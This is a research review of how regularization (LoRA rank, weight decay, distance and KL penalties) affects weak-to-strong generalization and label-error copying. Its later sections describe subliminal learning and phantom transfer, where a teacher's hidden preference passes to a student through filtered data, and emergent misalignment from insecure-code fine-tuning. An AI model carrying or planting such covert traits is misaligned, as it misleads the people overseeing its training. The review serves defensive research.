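Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied which examples LoRA fails to fit. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Steele tracked examples that had each been labelled by 100 people, and used the majority label for training. Steele trained six models, with 66 million to 3 billion parameters, for five epochs on most of these examples plus 20,000 ordinary ones.

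Under LoRA, the loss on the most disputed examples rose in all six models, while the loss on undisputed examples generally fell. For RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, the loss on disputed examples rose by about 0.16. When Steele fully fine-tuned the four smaller models, the loss fell on both groups. Steele argues that a low-rank change can't fit both groups, so the student learns the clear examples at the expense of the disputed ones. If so, a low-rank student might also fail to fit some of a weak supervisor's wrong labels.

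The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank, though. Steele used a learning rate of 0.00002 throughout, which is probably too low for LoRA. RoBERTa reached only 54% to 60% accuracy with rank-4 LoRA, compared with 67% to 69% with full fine-tuning, so the LoRA runs may have stopped too early to fit the harder examples. Also, if the loss rose because low rank left too few directions for the weight change, raising the rank should have reduced the rise. In the largest model, the rise was instead larger at rank 16 (0.13) than at rank 4 (0.10), although only two of the three rank-16 runs finished.

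Steele also tested actual label errors by replacing up to 60% of the labels on undisputed tracked examples with random ones. The loss on those examples, averaged over training, rose from 0.719 to 0.728, which is too small a change to show that LoRA resists wrong labels.

Disputed labels can be correct, so a student that ignores them may avoid some of its supervisor's errors but also loses correct labels on hard questions. Steele concludes that low ranks may be counterproductive when the training data contains genuine ambiguity.

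### The cost of unnecessary rank

The theoretical case for a rank limit is clearer when the label errors are random. In *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, Arunan (2026) analyses a linear model in which the task requires a weight change of rank r*. The matrix has d rows and columns, and the student fits n noisy labels as well as its rank limit r allows. Its excess error, meaning its error beyond what the best possible model would have, behaves as follows:

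- If r is below r*, the student can't represent the whole task. The error is at least half the sum of the squares of the missing singular values, however much data there is.
- If r is r* or higher, the error is proportional to rd/n. Each unnecessary direction fits noise, so the error grows linearly with rank.

In a simulation with r* = 4, the error was lowest at rank 4, at 0.334. It was 0.539 at rank 6 and 1.831 at rank 32. Leaving the model unchanged would have given 0.5, so at rank 6 training already did more harm than good. (The simulation used a simple approximation to the best fit, not the best fit itself.)

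A penalty can remove this cost. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and penalizing it subtracts the same amount from each one and sets the smallest to zero. At strength 1, it would turn the earlier example's singular values of 3 and 1 into 2 and 0. With such a penalty, the error in Arunan's simulation was 0.265 at rank 4 and stayed there at every higher rank. But Arunan calculated the penalty strength from the true noise level, which a developer wouldn't know. (One of the paper's theorems, as printed, would make this result impossible, apparently because it has r where it should have r*.)

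Arunan's experiments with real language models are less convincing. They used 500 training examples and ranks from 1 to 128. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the loss on a sentiment task stayed between 0.385 and 0.403 from rank 1 to rank 64, then jumped to 0.519 at rank 128. RoBERTa's accuracy on the same task fell from 90% at rank 32 to 65% at rank 128. Neither result looks like linear growth. Arunan used the same learning rate and a fixed multiplier at every rank, whereas the rule from Chen and colleagues would have halved the rate between ranks 32 and 128, so unstable training is a likely explanation for the sudden drop in accuracy.

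*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared several learning rates and found that a high rank can help. Its best high-rank LoRA runs scored 1.07 points higher than rank 8 on school mathematics problems and 3.28 points higher on programming problems.

Other theory links rank to overfitting. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA with one of its two matrices frozen at random values. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows roughly with the square root of r/N, where r is the LoRA rank and N is the number of training examples. The proof requires a separate cap on the size of the trainable entries, because limiting rank does not limit their size.

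Like Li and Zhang's bound, both theories measure error against labels of the same kind as the training labels, so neither covers a weak supervisor's systematic errors. In Arunan's result, r* becomes the rank needed to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including its systematic mistakes. A preference for long answers might need only one direction in the weight change, and then no usable rank limit would exclude it. If that direction also has the largest singular value, lowering the rank removes parts of the task before it removes the preference.

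### Combining a distance limit with a noise correction

Ju and colleagues took an older approach, which combines layer-wise distance limits like Li and Zhang's with a correction for label noise. Their theory refines the distance measure using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves, so that moving the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat adds little to the distance. The resulting bound for the CIFAR-10 network was 2.26, far below the earlier bounds of a million or more. The training method doesn't use the Hessian.

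The correction needs an estimate of how often each class receives each label. Suppose 20% of the labels in a yes/no task are randomly flipped. For an example labelled "yes", the corrected loss is

$$1.33\times\text{loss for "yes"} \;-\; 0.33\times\text{loss for "no"}$$

and the reverse for "no". Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label.

Ju and colleagues tested the method on six sets of images, including photographs, paintings and sketches. Programs had generated the training labels, and between 35% and 63% of them were wrong. Errors of this kind can follow patterns in the images, which makes them more like a weak supervisor's errors than random flips are. Averaging the published accuracies over the six sets gives:

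| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | 61.2% |
| Noise correction only | 65.2% |
| Distance limit only | 68.1% |
| Both | 68.8% |

The distance limit alone added 6.9 points to early stopping, much more than the 1.6 points that Li and Zhang found with labels from another network. The gain ranged from 3.5 points on infographics to 13 on photographs, which would make sense if pretraining had prepared the network better for photographs.

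The correction added only 0.7 points to the distance limit. Its guarantee assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A supervisor that is wrong on every question containing a negation violates this assumption, and the correction treats those questions like all the others in their class.

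## Direct tests on weak-to-strong benchmarks

Most of the experiments on penalties and limits described so far used random label errors, true labels or older image classifiers. Few researchers have added a weight regularizer to weak-to-strong training and measured the change in PGR. The best-known trial found no significant gain from stronger weight decay or dropout, or from limiting the LoRA rank, but the published account is too brief to rule out a useful effect.

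### The trial by Burns and colleagues

In an appendix on methods that mostly failed to help, Burns and colleagues list several attempts to restrict how the student's weights change:

- Stronger weight decay and dropout gave no significant improvement.
- LoRA gave no improvement, even when the team swept the rank.
- Linear probing followed by fine-tuning gave no improvement. This method trains a new output layer on the frozen pretrained model first, and only then trains all the weights. It is meant to stop a badly initialised output layer from damaging the pretrained features early in training.
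- Averaging the student's weights over the course of training, with more weight on recent steps, gave no improvement.

They report little else about these tests, and give no table of results, penalty strengths, dropout rates, LoRA ranks, model pairs or tasks. They describe the experiments as preliminary and say that they did not tune each method optimally, so some may still work with better tuning. "Significant" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a statistical test or just mean that any gain was small.

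The strength of the decay matters most here. In the earlier fine-tuning example, even ten times the usual coefficient shrank the weights by only 1%, so a test could use much stronger decay than that example's usual setting and still hardly regularize the student. The LoRA result is less surprising, since even a rank-1 adapter can store a supervisor's mistakes.

The ordinary student was also already partly regularized. On the language tasks, the team stopped training when the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest. Early stopping and weight decay filter errors in similar ways, at least in linear models, so a penalty added to early stopping has less error left to remove. The output layer also started from the pretrained weights for the words "0" and "1" rather than random values, which may be why training it separately first did not help.

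### How often students copy their supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues suggest that they got this result because their students were bad at imitating the weak labels, so there may have been little imitation for a regularizer to prevent. They add that regularization could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

The evidence is that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially steeply on questions the supervisor got wrong, and the decline remained when the team measured cross-entropy (how much probability the student gave to the supervisor's answers) instead of counting matching answers. This is called inverse scaling, because larger models usually fit their training labels better. The team cites two earlier distillation studies in which networks similarly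 struggled to match another network's predictions, even when they had enough capacity.

Lower agreement does not by itself mean higher accuracy. On yes/no questions, a student gains a correct answer whenever it contradicts a wrong label and loses one whenever it contradicts a right label. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that agrees with its supervisor on 85% of questions, including two thirds of the supervisor's errors, has an accuracy of 75%. The table shows what happens if a regularizer then lowers agreement by five points:

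| Labels the student newly contradicts | Agreement | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no regularizer) | 85% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Only wrong ones | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Half wrong, half right | 80% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Only right ones | 80% | 70% | 0 |

One of the other failed experiments may fit the third row. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students matched the original labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by contrast, small artificial networks learned from a two-layer supervisor, and the student's improvement over its supervisor roughly equaled the disagreement between them, so nearly all of the disagreement was useful. Both quantities measured distance between predicted probabilities, not accuracy, so the comparison with the language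 models is loose.

### Whether there was anything to prevent

Poor imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the same students lost substantial accuracy by fitting the weak labels. On the language tasks, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues found that choosing when to stop training using true labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than using weak labels. Large students copied fewer errors than small ones, but they also had more correct knowledge to lose. A regularizer that kept students from copying the supervisor's errors could therefore have improved their accuracy.

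The same paper includes a regularizer that did achieve this, though it acts on the student's predictions instead of its weights. The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student toward a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes":

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{weak label} + \alpha\times\text{student's own answer}$$

For example, suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently favours "yes". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, so training no longer pushes the student toward "no". The loss reduces the influence of labels the student disagrees with, while a weight penalty resists changes whichever labels cause them. The rounding threshold makes half the answers in each batch "yes", which relies on the datasets having equal numbers of each answer.

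With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For supervisor-student pairs with a large gap, it also reduced the advantage of early stopping on true labels from 15 points to about 5. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain fine-tuning.

The difference between large and small students also matters for the weight-decay trial. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, and kept the full GPT-4 for later evaluation. If they tested weight decay and dropout the same way, they mostly tested students with less overfitting to prevent. The confidence loss would have looked useless too if it had been tested only on such students.

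The two experiments in which imitation was easiest also give little support to the suggestion that regularization matters more for good imitators. In one, the students were linear classifiers that could reproduce their supervisor exactly. They were trained with a light L2 penalty, the default in a standard software library, and were still hardly more accurate than their supervisors. With about 13,000 training examples and a loss averaged over them, that default is a λ of only about 0.00008, so the experiment doesn't show what a strong penalty would have done.

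In the other experiment, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict. The confidence loss reached an average PGR of 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, though it helped on several individual tasks. The team reports no results for a weight penalty in this setting, but the finding suggests that a regularizer can fail when copying is very easy.

### What the early-stopping evidence supports

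Later theory papers sometimes cite this work as stronger evidence for regularization than it is. Moniri and Hassani write that their ridge-regression results align with Burns and colleagues, who they say "show that student regularization is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization". The positive evidence in Burns and colleagues' paper comes from early stopping based on true labels and from the confidence loss. Weight decay, the method closest to a ridge penalty, gave no significant improvement in their tests.

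The evidence also does not show that regularization is necessary. Burns and colleagues trained their chess students for five epochs and their reward models for one, both without early stopping. Nearly all of these students still outperformed their supervisors, although the gain was close to zero for chess students with the smallest supervisors. The ordinary runs may have included some weight decay, since the team calls the amount it tested "stronger", but probably too little to matter.

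Treating early stopping as evidence for ridge penalties also relies on the two methods being similar. Wu and colleagues note that their ridge framework does not directly capture early stopping in weak-to-strong training, despite the general connection between early stopping and regularization.

### EleutherAI's penalized probes

EleutherAI varied an L2 penalty in weak-to-strong experiments, but on a small classifier rather than the whole student. The team recorded the activations of the pretrained Llama 3 8B halfway through its 32 layers, then trained a logistic regression probe to predict the weak labels from them. They used the same supervisor and 21 datasets as in their main experiment.

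The team expected a stronger penalty to make the probe rely more on whatever was most prominent in the activations, which they hoped would be the task itself. They used the probe in three ways:

1. They took its predictions as the final answers.
2. They removed the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak labels, then fine-tuned the student on the rest.
3. They fine-tuned the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's.

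All three did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning overall. The probes failed badly on many datasets but occasionally beat the fine-tuned student on others. The best penalty was around 0.01, "when it works at all". The team found this value by comparing the probes' scores on true labels, so the method did poorly even with a well-chosen penalty.

A second kind of probe gave similar results. It answers each question according to the weak labels of the k most similar training examples, so a larger k smooths out more individual errors. On most datasets its performance steadily declined as k rose above 50.

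These experiments do not test weight decay in fine-tuning. The probe's penalty shrinks only a few thousand new weights that contain no pretrained knowledge, while weight decay in full fine-tuning also shrinks the billions of pretrained weights that produce the activations. Unlike most fine-tuned models, a probe also trains long enough for its penalty to take full effect.

Freezing the model also makes a big difference by itself. With true labels, Burns and colleagues found that linear probes averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. EleutherAI's probes could therefore have lost to fine-tuning at any penalty strength, and only comparing probes with each other isolates the penalty's effect. Among the probes, a moderate penalty did best, which is mildly encouraging for linear theory, but the advantage was too small and inconsistent to make the probes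 useful.

Fine-tuning a student on weak labels can make the correct answers easier to read from its activations. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels and then trained a linear probe on top with true labels. Average accuracy was 78%, which closed 60% of the gap between probing the original model and fine-tuning it on true labels. A penalty that kept the student very close to its pretrained weights might have prevented some of this improvement along with the errors copied from the supervisor.

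EleutherAI's ordinary student was already restricted in several ways. It used LoRA at rank 8, early stopping based on weak labels, and a confidence loss with α = 0.5. EleutherAI tested the confidence loss separately, and it beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). A study of this size could easily miss the effect of a weight penalty if it were similarly small and variable.

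Another experiment used the student's own predictions to keep it closer to what it had learned in pretraining. The team relabelled the training data with the fine-tuned student's answers, trained a fresh copy of the student on them, and repeated the process. This did not consistently improve on the original student.

EleutherAI conclude that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. In that case, no regularizer could add much. They warn that the result may not hold for larger models, and estimate that their two models fall in the range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect from the confidence loss.

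### Frozen features in a vision test

In an image-classification experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two more capable networks. These had learned from unlabelled images with a method called DINO. The team kept their features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on 40,000 weakly labelled images:

| Student | Trained on weak labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
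|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Vision transformer | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Even with frozen features, the strictest form of distance limit, the students recovered about half of the gap. But the experiment has no comparison with partly or fully trainable features, and the two students trained for different lengths of time (20 epochs and 5), so it doesn't show whether freezing helped.

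### Later studies

More recent work on overfitting to weak labels has mostly changed the labels or the loss. The largest gains come from better labels. Shi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B on grade-school mathematics, training all of the student's weights for two epochs. Keeping only the questions on which the supervisor gave the same answer in a large share of ten attempts raised PGR from 0.07 to 0.99. They then added the improved student's more consistent answers to the discarded questions, which raised PGR to 1.21, so the student outperformed the strong ceiling.

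Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. The change in PGR looks large because the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart. The gain is still much larger than any reported for a weight regularizer on these benchmarks. However, it depended on a filtering threshold whose best value varied a lot between tasks, so this approach also has a tuning problem.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly changes which labels the student learns from, with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B. The coefficient λ in its training loss sets how much a second training task counts, in which the model learns to predict whether it knows an answer, and does not penalize the model's weights.

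Other studies vary the loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compares two forms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. The ordinary form heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to an answer that the supervisor gives high probability. The reverse form mainly penalizes a student for giving high probability to an answer that the supervisor gives low probability. In tests with GPT-2 models on judging harmlessness, the reverse form did consistently better when both versions included a confidence term, which itself gave a modest improvement.

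The divergence in the GPT-2 study is between the student and its supervisor, so minimising it makes the student fit the weak labels. The KL penalty common in reinforcement learning from human feedback instead keeps a model's outputs close to those it gave before training. That penalty resembles a distance penalty, but it measures changes in the model's outputs rather than its weights.

Studies also often use the same regularizer throughout, so they can't isolate its effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, but trains the students with the confidence loss in the main comparison. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses LoRA as its standard fine-tuning method while testing ways to select or reweight labels. Comparing its results with those of Shi and colleagues, who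 trained all the weights, would not reveal LoRA's effect either, because the models and data also differ.

The LoRA study also shows how a poor choice of models can make PGR useless for testing a penalty. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, the supervisor outperformed the strong ceiling on two of the four tasks, so PGR was meaningless there. On grade-school mathematics, the supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling 12.6%, so a 0.2-point gain in accuracy would have raised PGR by 0.2. A gain that small could easily arise by chance on a typical test set.

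The table lists the direct tests of weight restrictions, with the confidence loss for comparison:

| Supervisor and student | Task | Regularizer | Settings tried | Change in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family, pairs not reported | Not reported | Stronger weight decay | Not reported | No significant improvement, size not reported |
| GPT-4 family, pairs not reported | Not reported | Dropout | Not reported | No significant improvement, size not reported |
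| GPT-4 family, pairs not reported | Not reported | LoRA | Rank swept, values not reported | No improvement, size not reported |
| GPT-4 family, pairs not reported | Not reported | Linear probe, then fine-tuning | Not reported | No improvement, size not reported |
| GPT-4 family, pairs not reported | Not reported | Weight averaging | Not reported | No improvement, size not reported |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 21 language datasets | L2 penalty on a probe | Strength swept, best near 0.01 | Worse than fine-tuning overall |
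| AlexNet, two DINO networks | Image classification | Frozen features | One setting | No unfrozen comparison |
| GPT-4 family, smallest and largest | 22 language datasets | Confidence loss | α rising to 0.75 | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 21 language datasets | Confidence loss | α = 0.5 | Better on 16 datasets, not significant on average |

L2-SP and KL penalties toward the pretrained model seem to have no published PGR results. These are the penalties that could restrain a student strongly without erasing what it learned in pretraining, so testing them would be more informative than another run with slightly stronger weight decay.

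## When a penalty makes the student take on more of the supervisor's bias

The case for regularizing depends on the supervisor's errors requiring larger weights, or larger changes to the weights, than the task does. If a systematic error needs a smaller weight change than the task, a penalty suppresses the task more than the error. In recent experiments, regularization made language models more likely to pick up a hidden preference from their training data, in some cases raising the share of answers that showed it from almost nothing to a large majority. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary wrong labels.

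### When the error is cheaper than the task

Weight decay worked well in the earlier example with unequal variances because the task depended on a high-variance direction and the supervisor's errors were in low-variance ones. Now suppose the true function depends on a direction with variance 0.25, where its weight is 2. The supervisor has learned that weight correctly, but also a spurious weight of about 0.35 in a direction with variance 4. Its squared error is 0.5, as before.

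The student keeps the share s/(s + λ) of the supervisor's weight in a direction of variance s. At λ = 1, it keeps 80% of the error and 20% of the truth. The last column of the table gives its accuracy on yes/no questions with Gaussian inputs:

| Penalty strength λ | Truth kept | Error kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80.4% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 98% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 60.8% |
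| 10 | 2% | 29% | 53.8% |

At λ = 1 the PGR is −1, so the student is as far below its supervisor as the ceiling is above it. Every positive λ lowers accuracy. Squared error improves at most from 0.5 to 0.499, at a λ of about 0.0085.

In this example, the student's weight on the error still shrinks, but more slowly than its weight on the truth. A penalty can also increase the weight on the error if the student has more than one way to fit the same labels. Suppose the supervisor gives the same wrong answer, coded as 1, to 100 questions of one type. The student can fit these labels with a shared weight that acts on every question of the type, with 100 separate weights that act on one question each, or with a mixture of the two.

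If all the weights grow at the same pace, as they roughly do under Adam, the shared weight and each separate weight end at 0.5, and the student repeats half of the mistake on a new question of this type. The squares of these weights add up to 25.25. The smallest total that still fits the labels is 0.99, with a shared weight of 0.99 and separate weights of 0.01. Given enough training, a small L2 penalty in the loss therefore makes the student repeat 99% of the mistake on new questions. With n questions the share is n/(n + 1), so more labels of this type also strengthen the bias. If the supervisor had been right about these questions, the same penalty would have helped the student learn the correct rule.

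### A pretrained start that already contains the error

A distance penalty leaves the student's weights between its pretrained weights and the supervisor's, so no value of λ removes an error that both share. For example, if the pretrained student puts half as much weight on a spurious feature as the supervisor does, the trained student will put at least that much weight on it at any λ.

The penalty can still keep the student from learning the true weight in the meantime. In the reversed example, suppose the pretrained student already has all of the spurious weight and none of the true weight. At λ = 1, it keeps all of the spurious weight and learns 20% of the true weight. Its accuracy is 58.8%, compared with 60.8% under weight decay of the same strength and 80.4% with no penalty.

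Li and Cai provide a formula that covers the linear cases in which the student starts at zero. Write f for the true function, e for the supervisor's error and T for the student's learning rule, which turns a set of labels into a trained student. The student's squared error is

$$\lVert\, Te - (f - Tf)\,\rVert^2$$

Here Te is the part of the supervisor's error that the student learns, and f − Tf is the part of the task that the student would miss even with true labels. With a distance penalty, the second term becomes the part of the difference between the truth and the student's starting point that the student would miss.

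The supervisor's accuracy depends only on e, so it does not determine how much error the student inherits. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether most of the supervisor's error lies in directions the student can represent.

The two terms can also cancel. Suppose a supervisor exaggerates the truth by half and all variances are equal. A penalty of λ = 0.5 then gives a student that matches the truth exactly, whereas the same penalty with true labels would shrink the student's predictions to two thirds of their correct size.

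### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by constructing artificial weak labels. They started from the true labels in each dataset and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's accuracy. In different versions, they flipped:

- random labels;
- the labels of the longest prompts;
- the labels of the shortest prompts;
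- the labels on which the strong ceiling was least confident;
- the labels that the strong ceiling predicted correctly with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these versions, although all the labels were equally accurate. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

The experiment with linear classifiers also combined systematic and random errors. The supervisor used only the first 300 features of each question, and some of its labels were then flipped at random. A student that used all the features was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, having filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

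A supervisor's systematic errors can come from an imbalance in its training data. For example, if most waterbirds in the training photographs are shown against water, a model may learn to judge the bird by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed this case with linear models on pretrained features. The minority group, such as waterbirds on land, makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the supervisor's labelled data, $\eta_u$ of the student's weakly labelled data and $\eta_t$ of the test data.

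If weak labels are plentiful and the two models represent the group in unrelated ways, the error due to the imbalance is proportional to

$$(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the supervisor}, \qquad (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 \text{ for the student}$$

The supervisor's labels are most reliable for the mixture of groups it was trained on, but the student learns from those labels on the mixture in its own data. Suppose $\eta_\ell$ is 0.4, $\eta_u$ is 0.1 and the test data is balanced. The student's term is nine times the supervisor's (0.09 against 0.01). If the groups are far enough apart, the student is worse than its supervisor overall, no matter how many weak labels are added. If $\eta_u$ equals $\eta_\ell$, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough weak labels.

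Experiments on four image datasets were consistent with this. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, making the student's data more balanced reduced the student's advantage. All the students were new output layers on frozen pretrained networks. Freezing the pretrained layers is equivalent to putting an infinite distance penalty on them, so even that penalty does not remove the problem.

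Liu and colleagues analyze the smallest weights that fit the labels and did not vary a penalty on the output layer. They argue that a ridge penalty would not change their main conclusions. As a remedy, they retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that puts less pressure on it to fit labels that strongly contradict its predictions. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

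### Regularization and hidden preferences

The strongest experimental evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to that preference. For instance, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student often then names the cat as its favourite animal.

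Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested whether regularization prevents subliminal learning. The teacher and student were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team measured transfer mainly by asking the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways and collecting 20 answers to each version. Because low-rank adapters need higher learning rates, the team tried several rates for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning. They reported results at the rate with the strongest transfer, leaving out students whose answers had become incoherent.

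After training on 25,800 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. For all four animals tested, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256.

This corrects an earlier result from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who used the same learning rate at every rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they found no transfer under full fine-tuning and the strongest transfer at middle ranks. Their students named the wolf in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall with a shared learning rate, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank.

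They then penalized the adapter's weights by shrinking them after every optimizer step. An adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so this works like a penalty on distance from the pretrained model and can be just as strong. They tried L2 strengths from 10 to 1,000, far above the usual 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a strength of 100 removes 2% of each adapter weight at every step. They also tested an L1 penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from each weight and sets the smallest ones to zero.

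With 10,000 number sequences, high-rank students barely acquired the preference unless the team added a penalty. The second setting in the table is phantom transfer, in which a Gemma-3-4B student learns from a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher has a preference such as a liking for Catholicism, and filters remove every answer that refers to it. For full fine-tuning, the penalty acts on the distance from the pretrained weights. The figures come from single runs and give the share of answers that name the teacher's preference:

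| Data | Student | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | Rank 8 | 62% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Number sequences | Rank 128 | 0% | 80% | 78% |
| Number sequences | Rank 256 | Very low | 71% | 79% |
| Filtered answers | Rank 8 | 54% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Filtered answers | Rank 256 | 26% | 38% | 52% |
| Filtered answers | Full fine-tuning | 14% | 19% | 21% |

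The penalty raised a rank-256 student to about the level of an unpenalized rank-8 student on both kinds of data. In the last row, which tests L2-SP itself, the increase was small.

The weight changes suggest why the penalty had this effect. In the rank-128 student, the L2 penalty raised the share of the change's squared norm that lay in a single direction from 15% to 87%. When the team kept only that direction in each matrix, the student still named the cat in 72% of its answers. An L2 penalty on the two LoRA matrices acts roughly like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, so it favours changes with few directions. In Arunan's simulation, a nuclear-norm penalty removed random noise and kept the task, but in Feng and colleagues' experiment the few directions that survived carried the hidden preference.

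More data also strengthened transfer. With 500,000 number sequences, students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly, as did the fully fine-tuned student. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues explain that memorising separate examples gets harder with each new one, while learning what they have in common does not. They therefore count additional data as a form of regularization. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, a shortage of labels regularizes the student instead, but under both accounts more labels can pass on more of the teacher's bias.

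*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a similarly weak effect of rank when data is plentiful. Training on 100,000 number sequences multiplied the probability of the answer that matches the teacher's trait by a geometric mean of about 48 at rank 8 and 31 at rank 256.

### Bias complexity and the best rank

Feng and colleagues suspect that regularization helped the preference spread because a favourite animal is a simple trait. They hypothesize that the amount of regularization that transfers a bias most strongly depends on how complex the bias is. A penalty should favour a simple bias, but too tight a restriction should prevent the student from learning a complex one.

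They tested this with a teacher that answers in French whenever a question contains a female name. This behaviour transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well at ranks 1 and 2. Reproducing the behaviour in full took about three directions of the teacher's own weight change. With another teacher, trained to count letters, ranks 1 to 128 worked about equally well, but full fine-tuning gained about half as much accuracy.

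A small experiment on handwritten digits gave a clearer result. When the team limited the rank of the teacher's weight change, the student's accuracy stopped improving at about the same rank. All of these results are preliminary, and the language-model tests used only one teacher per behaviour, so they cannot separate the complexity of the behaviour from the rank of the teacher's adapter.

If the hypothesis is right, a rank limit protects a student only against biases more complex than the task, and a preference for long answers probably isn't one of them.

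### From hidden preferences to wrong labels

None of these experiments measured PGR. A list of random numbers has no correct continuation, so a student that picks up the teacher's love of cats has not learned a wrong answer to its training task. A weak supervisor's errors are in the labels, and learning them takes up capacity the student could use to learn the correct answers. The experiments still undermine the general idea that keeping a student close to its pretrained weights makes it pick up fewer unintended traits.

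Transfer through number sequences also depends heavily on a shared base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million sequences written by a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. A weak supervisor is usually a different, smaller model than its student.

Phantom transfer works across model families, and it resembles weak labelling more closely, because the answers probably keep faint traces of the preference. For the Catholicism preference, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the filtered answers. LoRA rank had a milder effect on phantom transfer, though, and for some preferences transfer was about the same at every rank.

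The choice of learning rate matters too. The rate with the strongest transfer shows how bad the result can be, but a developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. With that choice, transfer through number sequences still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, and was low at every rank for owls and dogs. In phantom transfer, every LoRA rank still transferred the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning.

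The preference may also appear only under particular prompts. Nief and colleagues' rank-32 student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with an empty one.

### KL penalties against broad misalignment

Penalties on a model's outputs have stopped some unwanted traits from spreading. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as code with hidden security holes, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried to prevent this with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to those of the original model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA, once per setting. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

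| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced harmful answers to general questions by 90% or more, and it also reduced what the model learned from its training data by 31% to 62%. A squared-distance penalty on the model's internal activations had almost no effect on either.

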